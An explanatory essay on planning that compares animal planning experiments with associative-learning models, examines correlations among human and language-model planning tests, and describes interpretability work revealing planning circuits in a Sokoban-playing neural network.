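An experimenter can tell a person that two puzzles are alike, but an animal has to learn what matters through training. Most of the argument about animal planning is about what the animals learned from that training.

Scrub jays store food in places where they have learned to expect no breakfast the next morning. Critics replied that jays store food naturally, so the behaviour might come from a special adaptation for storing food. To avoid this objection, *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) tested ravens on tool use and bartering, for which they have no known natural predisposition. Ravens rarely use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild.

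In the tool task, ravens first learned that dropping a particular stone into a box released food, and that some other objects did not work. The next day they saw the box with food in it but had no stone. An hour later, in a different place, they could take one object from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. The box came back 15 minutes later. The bartering task was similar but used a token, a bottle cap that the birds had practised exchanging with a person for food. Five ravens took part, four in each task.

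In later experiments, the delay lasted 17 hours, or the tray also held a small piece of food. When there was food on the tray, birds that took the stone or token gave up a guaranteed snack now for a better one later. The table shows how often the birds took the useful object.

| Conditions | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
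| Food on the tray, 15-minute delay | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Food on the tray, no delay | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Guessing would be right one time in four without the food and one time in five with it. The birds did not always exchange the tokens they had taken; in the first experiment they exchanged about 78 per cent. One raven dropped out of the tool experiments after she invented a way to open the box without the stone.

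Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens are domain-general planners on a par with apes. They gave particular weight to first trials, because a bird could not yet have learned that a saved object would be useful later. In all eight first trials (some birds did both tasks) the raven took the right object, and in six it went on to use it. The ravens also turned down food far more reliably when the reward was close. Kabadayi and Osvath argued that birds that simply liked the stone would have taken it equally often with and without a delay. The ravens did want the food, since they took it every time in a control where the tray held no stone or token.

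### How a learner without foresight takes the stone

*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) appeared the following year and offered a different explanation. Lind simulated the raven experiments with a learner that stores two kinds of value. The first, v, is the value of doing a particular thing in a particular situation, such as taking the stone when it is on a tray. The second, w, is the value of the situation itself. Food has a built-in value, u, and everything else gains value only by coming before something good, which psychologists call *conditioned reinforcement*. Dog and rabbit trainers use it when they sound a clicker before each treat until the animal will work for the click.

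After doing B in situation S and finding itself in situation S′, the learner makes two adjustments:

- v(S, B) changes by α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B)]
- w(S) changes by α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Both numbers therefore move part of the way towards the value of whatever came next. Lind set the learning rate α to 0.2, the value of good food to 6, and the starting v of every action to 1.

In one practice trial, the bird takes the stone, encounters the box, drops the stone in and gets food. Taking the stone led only to the box, which has no value yet (w = 0), so the value of taking it falls from 1 to 0.8. Dropping the stone in led to food, so the value of that action rises by 0.2 × (6 − 1), from 1 to 2. The box was also followed by food, so its value rises by 0.2 × 6, from 0 to 1.2.

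On the second trial, the value of taking the stone rises from 0.8 to 0.88, because it leads to a box worth 1.2. The food has begun to raise the value of an earlier action in the sequence. The values below show how this continues if every trial succeeds, leaving out a small cost that Lind attached to each action.

| Practice trials | Value of the box | Value of taking the stone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
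| 2 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 35 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Meanwhile the learner also handles the useless objects. Lind assumed five such experiences, which lower the value of taking one from 1 to about 0.33. When offered the tray, the learner picks each object with probability proportional to e^v, where v is the value of taking it, so it favours objects with higher values. After the eight practice trials that Lind assumed for the stone, it takes the stone about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the ravens. After the 35 trials that the ravens had with the token, it takes the token about 99 per cent of the time, as the ravens did.

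This arithmetic is simpler than Lind's simulation, in which 500 artificial birds sometimes chose badly and kept learning during the tests. The simulation closely matched the ravens' results with the token but scored lower than they did with the stone, perhaps because hand-raised ravens begin with more experience of objects than an artificial bird. The simulated birds also scored perfectly without a delay and lower with one. Lind explains that every use of the object led to food when there was no delay, but only every second use did when there was one. The learner does not estimate how far off the reward is.

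By the strict definition, this learner does not plan, because it never considers the box while it looks at the tray. Its stored number summarises what has usually followed, much as the table in the delivery robot's Program B stored the results of somebody else's planning. *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018), a reply to critics, defines flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in domains for which it has no predisposition. Lind points out that the learner meets this definition. The definition is functional, so both mechanisms fit it.

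The ravens' first trials are inconclusive because the birds had already learned the objects' values in practice sessions. Similarly, in an earlier study, *Great apes can defer exchange*, Osvath and Persson (2013) acknowledged that after so much training their apes might have picked the exchange object because it was a "heavily reinforced stimulus".

Lind's model underestimated how often the ravens chose the food on the tray in the token task, and Lind had to set the values of the two foods without measurements of how much the ravens liked each. Lind also ran the model on an experiment by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, in which orangutans and bonobos saved tools for later. The fit was poorest in the final part, where apes got a reward for bringing back the tool without using it. The two apes tested brought it back on 2 of 16 occasions, fewer than the model predicted. The model did match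 the animals in scoring lower overall on the ape experiment than on the raven one, because the apes had less practice and no training with the useless objects. A difference between species may therefore only reflect a difference in training.

### Several useful tools

In the raven experiments, only one object on the tray had ever led to good food, so a bird that took the most valuable object would always be right. A 2018 experiment by Kirsten Dickerson and colleagues avoided this confound. Children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they valued equally, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, although they could remember the problem.

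Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, designed a harder test for birds. The team included researchers on both sides of the argument and registered the design in advance. Crows learned to use a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform, and a hook to operate a food dispenser. They then practised a routine in which they saw the tube loaded with food, waited five minutes next door, chose one of five objects from a tray, and returned to the tube ten minutes later. If the tube held only apple and the tray held meat, the right choice was to take the meat.

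In the test, the crows instead saw the platform and the dispenser alternately. The stick had brought them the most food in recent trials, so a bird choosing by overall value should have taken it. Four crows reached this stage. One chose the right tool in nine of ten trials, two chose it in seven of ten, and one chose it in three of ten, while guessing would give two of ten. For the three successful birds, these results rule out choice by a fixed ranking of the objects, including the ranking in Lind's current model.

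Boeckle and colleagues acknowledge that their crow experiment does not rule out every associative explanation. The crows had only used the stone successfully with the platform. A bird that had learned which tool went with each device could see the platform, be reminded of the stone, and take it five minutes later without thinking about going back. In 2021 Dorottya de Mahy and two colleagues criticised the experiment in a comment, "New test, old problems", and the crow researchers replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*.

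Other experiments test subgoaling more directly. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave crows problems in which they needed one tool to get another. The crows could not see one stage from the next, and a distractor device held a tool that would not help. To succeed, a crow must keep track of things out of sight, so a rule of always moving towards visible food is not enough. But Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) had already warned, in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, that a range of mechanisms can produce such sequences. One is conditioned reinforcement, in which a tool gains value because it leads to food, and an earlier tool then gains value because it leads to that one.

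Lind's model could not account for food storing because it has no hunger. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (2023) describes a model with changing hunger, associative learning and a memory for what the bird stored and where. The model reproduced 28 published experiments, including the ones on planning, without simulating the future. The evidence from live birds is also mixed. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, reports that the scrub jays' preparation for a missing breakfast did not replicate in Canada jays. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, from late 2025, still treats it as an open question whether any non-human animal deliberately plans for the future.

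### Removing the box

The two explanations make different predictions when an animal learns something new about the future without acting on it. Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing or destroying the device in front of the bird before it chooses. A bird that predicts what it can get with the stone should lose interest in it at once and take the snack. Lind's learner would go on taking the stone, because nothing has changed the value it learned for the stone. Each useless choice lowers that value by a fifth, so a value of 6 would take five such choices to fall below 2, the value Lind gave the small food.

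The first choice after the change matters most, since both kinds of bird would switch eventually. Lind recommends testing without rewards, so that animals can't learn the right answer during the test, and points to a long tradition of such experiments. In a typical one, a rat learns to press a lever for a certain food, then comes to dislike that food while away from the lever. If the rat presses less as soon as the lever returns, with no food on offer, it must have used some knowledge of what the lever produces.

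A raven that kept taking the stone would be harder to interpret. It might have no foresight, or it might expect the experimenters to bring back the box, as they always had before. Testing a second group that saw the box removed and returned many times, and a third that saw it smashed, would help to separate these two explanations. A raven that switched immediately could not be relying only on stored values, but it might, for example, run through the whole sequence from tray to food or only check whether the box still exists.

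Varying the conditions has ruled out some explanations. Without its w values, Lind's learner counts only immediate rewards, so taking the stone never gains value and the learner ends up preferring the snack. The ravens did the opposite, so this simplest form of learning can't explain their behaviour. The crows' switches between stone and hook count against any fixed preference. The ravens' 99 per cent with tokens doesn't distinguish planning from learning, because a skilled planner would achieve it and so does Lind's learner after 35 practice trials.

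The same ambiguity affects the claim that the ravens plan in a domain-general way. They did well with both tools and tokens, and one learning rule can account for both results, so the ravens may have a general mechanism that isn't a planner. With such a mechanism, we would expect them to do well on a third task only after a comparable amount of practice. A planner that knew how a new device worked could choose the right object for it the first time.

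## Correlations between scores on different planning tests

Kabadayi and Osvath judged ravens to be domain-general planners because the birds did well at both a tool task and a bartering task. Another way to look for a general planning skill is to give many individuals several planning tests and see whether those who do best on one also do best on the others. Psychologists measure this with a correlation, which is 1 if scores on two tests rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that someone who scores in the top half on one test has about a two-in-three chance of scoring in the top half on the other.

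### Why a factor need not be a component

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability was responsible. Statistical models still use a version of his idea, the latent factor, which is an unobserved quantity assumed to explain why scores on different tests correlate. In the simplest model, each person has some amount of one factor, and each test has a *loading*, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The rest of each score comes from influences specific to that test.

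The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should have pairwise correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations. With three tests they can nearly always find loadings that fit, but ten tests have 45 correlations and only ten loadings, so a good fit is informative about the pattern of scores.

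Scores on different tests can correlate even if no single mechanism underlies them, as Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Suppose the mind contains 100 small processes that matter equally and vary independently from person to person. Each test draws on 50 of them, picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 50. Two tests will share about 25 processes, and nearly always between 20 and 30. About half of the variation in scores on each test therefore comes from processes the other test also uses, so the correlation is about 25/50 = 0.5, even though there is no general ability.

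Thomson's model can also reproduce the finer pattern. If three tests draw on 64, 49 and 36 of the 100 processes, the first two share about 31, and their correlation is 31/√(64 × 49), or about 0.56. The other two correlations are 0.48 and 0.42. Spearman's model gave the same correlations with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which are the square roots of the proportions of processes each test draws on. An analyst with only the correlations cannot tell which model produced them.

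Spearman's and Thomson's accounts imply different effects of practice and injury. On Thomson's account, suppose chess and laboratory planning each draw on 50 processes and share 25. If practice at chess strengthens all 50 of its processes equally, laboratory planning improves by half as much. If a head injury destroys one process, scores fall slightly on about half of all tests. On Spearman's account, an injury to the general ability would lower scores on every test, and chess practice would help in the laboratory only if it improved the general ability, not just the ability specific to chess. Kieras and Bovair found that transfer was proportional to the number of rules two tasks had in common, which seems to fit Thomson's account better.

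In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another alternative, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. For example, a better memory makes it easier to learn a strategy, and the strategy then makes better use of memory. Suppose each of ten abilities ends up at its own natural limit plus 7.5 per cent of the combined final levels of the other nine. Even if the ten limits are unrelated, the final levels correlate at about 0.5. In this model, practice at one ability would help the others, but only through years of growth.

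Scores on two tests can also be uncorrelated when both tests depend on the same component, because correlations reflect differences between individuals. For example, a thousand delivery robots might run the same route-finding code but have cameras and wheels of varying quality. If one test is hard for robots with poor cameras and the other for robots with poor wheels, the scores may not correlate at all, although the same code plans every route. So the size of a correlation doesn't establish whether two tests rely on a shared planner.

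### Two tower puzzles

Psychologists often measure planning with the Tower of Hanoi or the similar Tower of London, which Tim Shallice introduced in 1982. In the Tower of London, three balls of equal size go on three pegs that hold one, two and three balls. In both puzzles, people try to reach a given arrangement in as few moves as possible, which requires thinking ahead and setting subgoals. The puzzles are not strictly isomorphic, since the Tower of London has 36 possible arrangements and the three-disk Tower of Hanoi has 27, but psychologists long treated them as if they were.

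If one planning skill accounted for most of the differences between people on these puzzles, the two sets of scores should agree closely. *A Tale of Two Towers* (Sheehan, 2015) reviews studies that gave both puzzles to the same participants, and the correlations range from 0.27 to 0.66. Humes and colleagues found a modest correlation in 1997, and Marilyn Welsh and colleagues found one of just under 0.4 in 1999. At that level, someone in the top half on one puzzle would have about a 62 per cent chance of being in the top half on the other, compared with 50 per cent if the scores were unrelated.

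Some of the disagreement could come from how the testers ran the sessions, for example how many attempts they allowed. *Towers of Hanoi and London* (2000) tested this with a version of the Hanoi puzzle that matched the London one on four points of procedure. Scores from the 39 adults who took both correlated in the same range as before, so procedure did not explain the disagreement.

Unreliable scores explain more of the low correlation between tests, because a test that gives inconsistent scores cannot correlate strongly with another test. When 45 children retook the Tower of Hanoi after 30 to 40 days, their two sets of scores correlated at only 0.5. Welsh and Huizinga (2001), in *The development and preliminary validation of the Tower of Hanoi-Revised*, tried to improve the test by writing 60 problems and keeping the 22 that agreed best with one another. In a new group of 50 people, the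 revised test had an internal consistency (a measure of how far the problems in a test agree) of 0.77, and it correlated at 0.53 with a revised Tower of London. If the London test was equally consistent, dividing 0.53 by 0.77 gives a correlation of about 0.69 between perfectly reliable versions. That is substantial, but some of the differences between people on each puzzle would still be unrelated to how they did on the other.

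The Tower of Hanoi and Tower of London puzzles seem to call on somewhat different abilities. Zook, Davalos and colleagues (2004), in *Working memory, inhibition, and fluid intelligence as predictors of performance*, tested 85 undergraduates. Working memory, inhibition (holding back a tempting response) and fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) all helped to explain Tower of Hanoi scores, but only fluid intelligence helped to explain Tower of London scores. *Role of working memory, inhibition, and fluid intelligence*, a study of 830 adults, found that memory for visual and spatial information also predicted Tower of London scores, while verbal memory and a standard test of inhibition did not. The ability the two puzzles share may therefore be fluid intelligence, which also affects many tests that are not considered planning tests.

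Sheehan's experiment with 29 preschool children is the best evidence for treating the puzzles as equivalent. When Sheehan matched the puzzles' procedure and structure, scores on them correlated strongly, and more strongly on the harder problems, where planning should matter most. But the scores also correlated highly with visual and spatial memory, so memory might explain the agreement as well as a shared planning mechanism could. The sample is also too small to estimate the correlations very precisely.

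*Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning* describes a continuing dispute over whether the Tower of London measures high-level control, lower-level procedural planning or the demands on working memory. Different ways of scoring it, such as counting correct solutions or timing the first move, may not measure the same thing. People rank in noticeably different orders on two puzzles with nearly the same equipment and the same instruction to think ahead, so a score on one such "planning test" is a weak basis for predicting who will plan a journey or a research project well.

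### Eight planning tests for language models

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested language models on 1,040 questions from 13 formally described domains, such as delivering parcels by truck and aeroplane. The set has 130 questions of each of eight types. The last two columns of the table give each type's average difficulty on two factors that they extracted from the results, with 0 as the average.

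| The model must give | Difficulty on factor 1 | Difficulty on factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| all the actions possible now | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| the first step of a plan that cannot be carried out | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| an action that brings the goal closer | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| the changes an action would cause | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| a fact that every successful plan must make true (a landmark) | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| a plan with its unnecessary steps removed | −0.8 | −3.2 |
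| an action that can never become possible | −1.1 | 3.6 |
| a fact that can never become true | −1.6 | 0.5 |

The question types were not assumed to match separate abilities, and the same caution applies to the question types in PlanBench. Huang and colleagues tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Each model answered in up to three ways: directly, after reasoning in writing, or as an agent that kept notes in files on which situations it had explored and which were dead ends. They treated each combination of model and answering method as one test-taker.

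In their one-factor model, each test-taker i has an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty bⱼ. The probability of a correct answer is σ(θᵢ − bⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It gives 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty, 88 per cent when ability is two points higher and 12 per cent when it is two points lower. The two-factor model gives each test-taker two abilities and each question two difficulties, and multiplies the probabilities:

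p = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂)

A test-taker two points above the difficulty on one factor and two points below it on the other has a 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10 per cent, chance of answering correctly. Raising the stronger ability by another two points increases this only to 12 per cent, so strength on one factor cannot make up for weakness on the other. If the model added the abilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, the same improvement would raise the chance from 50 to 88 per cent.

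The multiplying two-factor model fitted better than the one-factor model. Huang and colleagues compared the models by AIC, which measures fit with a penalty for each adjustable number in the model. Lower scores are better. The multiplying model scored 20,978 and the one-factor model 21,245. The adding model did worse than both, at 23,033.

This comparison, which used 27 test-takers from nine models, is less decisive than it looks. The two-factor model has 2,178 parameters and the one-factor model has 1,089, and the improvement in fit only slightly exceeds the penalty for the extra parameters. A related score, BIC, penalises each parameter more heavily as the sample grows. The published BIC figures also favour two factors, but they correspond to a sample of nine. With a sample of 27, the same formula favours one factor, with a BIC of 22,656 against 23,800 for two factors (lower is better).

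Predictions of answers left out of the fitting are better evidence. The one-factor model gave the actual answers an average probability (geometric mean) of about 70.0 per cent, compared with 72.3 for two factors, 72.6 for three and 72.7 for four. Most of the gain comes with the second factor, but predictions improve slightly with the third and fourth. These results support more than one factor but don't show that there are exactly two.

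They don't show that the abilities must multiply, either. The adding model gave both abilities the same weight on every question, so their sum was just one number. This made it the one-factor model with twice as many adjustable numbers, and it could hardly have fitted much better. A fairer adding model would have let some questions depend mostly on one ability and some mostly on the other. The one-factor model was also restricted, since it gave every question the same weight. A simpler analysis of average scores on the eight types, which does allow different weights, still found two sizeable dimensions. In the original data, they accounted for 62 and 25 per cent of the variance in scores between test-takers.

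### What improves with size

Huang and colleagues called the first factor operational reasoning, which covers checking what an action requires and what it changes. They called the second structural enumeration, which covers working out everything that could happen and what every plan must pass through. Planning software needs both. For example, LAMA, the planner that aims at landmarks, also has to check at every step which actions are possible.

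Larger models were much better on the first factor, operational reasoning, and hardly any better on the second, structural enumeration. In a regression of ability on model size and way of answering, the coefficients for size were 4.34 and 0.07 respectively. Written reasoning raised the first ability by 1.81 and lowered the second by 0.39, while keeping notes as an agent raised the first by 1.97 and lowered the second by 1.19. On 800 questions, the largest Qwen3.5 model got 48 per cent right when it answered directly, 54 per cent with notes and 62 per cent with written reasoning.

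The flat second factor partly reflects a test that almost every model failed. Models asked to name an action that can never become possible were right about 3 per cent of the time, and a test that every model fails cannot show which models are better. On the same kind of question, they were right about 60 to 70 per cent of the time when they could answer yes or no or pick from four options. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the yes-or-no questions and 25 per cent on the four-option ones. So the models may be much better at recognising an answer than at finding one, and the second factor could partly be a difference between kinds of answer.

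Huang and colleagues tested no proprietary models and none with more than 27 billion parameters. They say that larger models or different training might produce better structural reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro already solves more long planning problems than LAMA, even with random names, so the strongest models may not have the weakness found in small open ones.

### One factor across general benchmarks

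*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) covers a much wider range of tests and finds a single dominant factor. It analyses the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. It chooses the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than expected by chance in random data of the same size. Only one factor met this criterion. It explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

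Thomson's model could produce the same figure. If each benchmark drew on 75 of 100 independent processes, any two would share about 56 of them and correlate at about 0.75, and one factor would explain 75 per cent of the variance. Most benchmarks require a model to read a question, follow instructions, recall facts and write a well-formed answer, so extensive overlap is quite likely.

The number of factors researchers find depends on the tests, the models and the rule for counting factors. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. Zhu's data cover 12 benchmarks from July 2026, four of them meant to represent paid professional work or long tasks with tools. Among the 96 model configurations with complete scores, the correlation between benchmarks averaged 0.79, and parallel analysis kept one factor. The four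 professional and long-task benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

Zhu then tried to predict each benchmark's scores from the others. The average of the other benchmarks explained 77 per cent of the variance in the professional benchmarks, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The gain was small but consistent for the two linear methods, which predicted best. The single average did better with two other methods, which fitted less well. So the same scores can pass a test for one factor even though more factors would improve prediction, because a useful factor can be too small to distinguish from chance in 96 cases.

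Both papers also show that the factor is useful for choosing between models, because ordinary benchmark scores predict much of how models will rank on professional tasks. Whether this predictive power reflects one ability is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to.

The same test can also measure different abilities in different test-takers. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a search game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. People mostly struggled to remember where they had looked, and became almost perfect when they could see a record of their moves. The language models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a text description that added no new information. Low scores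 seem to reflect limited memory in people and trouble reading or using the picture in models.

### Common training and scale

The one-factor and two-factor results are compatible, partly because they come from different tests. Completing a long task on a computer requires most abilities at once, so analysts who compare only benchmarks of this kind cannot easily separate them. Huang and colleagues used short questions that isolate single steps of planning. Even on these questions, the first of the two dimensions accounted for 62 per cent of the variance, not far below the 75 per cent for general benchmarks.

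A large general factor can also appear because developers improve many separate abilities at the same time. Suppose language models plan chess moves and laboratory work with entirely separate components, and both components improve when developers build a larger model. Four small models each score 10 or 20 on each test, with one model for each of the four possible pairs of scores. Four medium models do the same with 40 and 50, and four large models with 70 and 80. The chess and laboratory scores are uncorrelated among models of the same size, but their correlation across all twelve models is 0.96.

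Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this happens in practice, and that the "capabilities" factor analysis extracts from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. According to Zhu, a single factor explained 72 per cent of the variance shared by the tests in Kearns's data, and it tracked the number of parameters. After Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers rarely publish the sizes of the newest models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although with so few models the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points.

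Adjusting for model size or date does not remove the correlations, so these factors don't fully explain them. A shared component could explain the rest, but so could better training data, longer training on written reasoning, or other choices that developers make for a whole model at once. Models from one family also share much of their training. This was one of the grounds for extending a finding from one planner to another, and it supports predictions about similar models even without a shared planning component.

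The predictions we can make from the factor depend on what causes it. If scale improves everything together, a larger model trained in the same way will probably be better at both chess and laboratory planning, but extra training on chess might not improve a model's laboratory planning. Yudkowsky claims that a system trained to superhuman level in mathematics would acquire most of what it needs to act in the physical world. Correlations across models trained on many kinds of data are weak support for this claim, because it is about the effects of focused training.

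### Supplying what a model lacks

Huang and colleagues also ran experiments that bear more directly on whether a factor corresponds to a component. If weak structural enumeration comes from an inability to list everything that can happen, a model should improve when given the list. They gave the largest Qwen3.5 model a computed list of the reachable facts or actions, meaning those that some series of moves leads to. In another condition, the model wrote a program to compute the list itself. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the three question types they assigned to structural enumeration.

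| The model must give | Written reasoning only | With the list supplied | With its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fact that can never become true | 57 | 70 | 35 |
| a landmark | 54 | 52 | 22 |
| an action that can never become possible | 7 | 10 | 8 |

The list clearly helped on the first type of question, and a Gemma model improved by a similar amount. A list whose errors pointed to the wrong answer reduced Qwen's accuracy by 23 points, while irrelevant text of the same length had no effect, so the model was using the list's content. The model's own programs usually failed because they described the problem wrongly. Whenever a program produced a correct list, the model answered correctly.

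When Huang and colleagues recalculated the two abilities with these results included, giving the model a list of the possible actions raised its structural enumeration score and left its operational reasoning score unchanged. They took this as support for two separate abilities. But nearly all of the gain came from one of the three types of question. If a single missing component explained the poor results on all three, supplying its output should have improved all three. The model still could not reliably name an impossible action when it had the list, so something else must make that question hard.

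The network's internal activity also gave no clear sign of two components. In one layer of the Qwen model, Huang and colleagues looked for the units whose activity best tracked a question's difficulty on each factor. The 50 best units for one factor included none of the 50 best for the other, but the selection rule made overlap impossible by assigning each unit to at most one factor. Difficulty was also easier to predict from the whole layer than from either group of 50. To find a planning component, researchers would need to identify activity that represents a plan, then change it and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

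## Planning mechanisms found inside game-playing networks

Researchers have run this kind of test on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled floor until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the best-studied design in 2019. It has no built-in planning program or model of the game. The network earned 10 points for solving a puzzle and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. Training made moves more likely if they led to reward.

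The trained network behaved like a planner anyway. It rivalled systems with a built-in planner, and its solve rate rose by 4.7 per cent when researchers let it process the first picture of the board ten times. But a large set of rules of thumb might perform just as well, as the delivery robot's Program C did on most floors.

### Reading a network's activity and changing it

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a Sokoban network of Guez's design. One probe was trained to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it, or that it never would. The probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square. With five possible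 answers, it had 160 adjustable weights, far too few to solve Sokoban. Probes that received the board instead of the network's activity did much worse, so the network itself must have worked out something about its future pushes.

A network can also carry information that its later parts don't use. For example, Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that probes could read the opponent's coming moves from a chess network's activity, but tampering with the squares involved had no clear direct effect on the move the network chose.

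Changing the network's activity, which researchers call an *intervention*, tests whether the network uses the patterns a probe finds. Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. The network normally takes the short route. They then added the pattern that their probe associated with "never" to the activity for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. With these changes, the network solved 90 to 99 per cent of the player puzzles by the long route, depending on the layer, and 56 to 81 per cent of the box puzzles. With random patterns of about the same size, it did so in 28 to 34 per cent of the player puzzles and 4 to 32 per cent of the box puzzles.

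Interventions are also harder to get right than probes. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network but withheld the results Bush and colleagues had published. On average, the agents rediscovered 76 per cent of the 11 main findings and did best on those from probes. They struggled to turn the probes into successful interventions and missed the finding that the network plans from both ends of a path.

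### One small board

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 channels, which are grids with one number for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all its layers three times, using small filters that combine the numbers on a square with those on the squares next to it.

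Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found 20 that each represent box movement in one direction. A high value on a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Ten more channels do the same for the player, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the *path channels*.

The small board below has one box (B), one target (T) and two walls (#), and its edges also count as walls.

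```
. . . . .
. B . # .
. . # . .
. . . T .
. . . . .
```

One push to the right would wedge the box permanently between the two walls. The solution is two pushes down and two to the right. The real network plays on 10-by-10 boards with four boxes, so this example simplifies how its procedure applies.

Filters that respond to boxes first put positive values in the "right" and "down" channels on the box's square. Filters that respond to targets put a positive value in the "right" channel on the square to the left of the target, because a box pushed right from that square lands on the target. The network also starts paths in the other directions, but they lead nowhere on this board.

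The paths then grow by about one square with each pass through a layer. Extension filters copy "down" from the box's square to the square below, and "right" to the square beside it. At the other end, they copy "right" backwards from the target. The filters that turn a path are weaker, so a path goes straight while it can. The path down from the box soon meets the path back from the target.

Meanwhile the path to the right runs into a wall, and there the network puts a negative value in the "right" channel. The extension filters spread negative values as well as positive ones, so this value travels back along the path and weakens "right" on the box's own square. Channels for different directions also suppress one another on the same square, which lets the stronger "down" drive "right" towards zero. This leaves the plan:

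```
. . . . .
. ↓ . # .
. ↓ # . .
. → → T .
. . . . .
```

Other channels turn this into a route for the player and pick the next step. After each push, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan the player just carried out.

### How well the planning terms fit

The path that grows back from the target is the nearest thing here to subgoaling. The square to the left of the target matters only because one more push from there puts the box on the target, and the network marks that square while the box is still far away. But the two half-paths grow until they meet, without any part of the network pursuing "get the box to this square" as a goal. Harder puzzles may require the player to move one box out of the way of another, as the General Problem Solver moved block C to get at block A. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain what makes the network switch between boxes.

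Obstacle detection fits better. The negative value at the wall marks a push that cannot work. At first it counts against only that push, but once it spreads to the earlier squares, it counts against the whole route.

The pruning and the choice of "down" together match replanning, since the route changes and the target stays the same. Much of this happens before the player has touched the box, so the network is revising a plan it has not yet carried out. Bush and colleagues also tried puzzles in which walls appeared or vanished during play. The network could still form workable plans, which is closer to what people mean by replanning. However, the network doesn't have to remember its goal, as a traveller with a ferry to catch does when a train is cancelled, because the target is in every picture of the board.

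The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied moves a box along whichever path connects first, or most strongly. This is usually the shortest path, because paths grow at a similar rate. But when the researchers started the network with two partly built paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of completion, it took the longer one, which had the higher value when it connected. When the longer path had three squares to go, the network took the shorter one. The path channels do not add up a penalty for each step, although every step reduced the reward in training.

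### Damaging and strengthening the parts

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels hold the plan by wiping the values that chosen channels carry from one move to the next. The network could still recompute values from the current picture, so it lost only its stored plan.

| Channels wiped | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| all 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| the 37 other channels | 10.5% |
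| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

Wiping 59 channels might do more harm than wiping 37 regardless of what they contain, so the random group makes the comparison fair. When equal numbers were wiped, losing path channels still did about four times as much damage. The other channels evidently contribute something too, but Taufeeque and colleagues could find no clear meaning for 21 of them.

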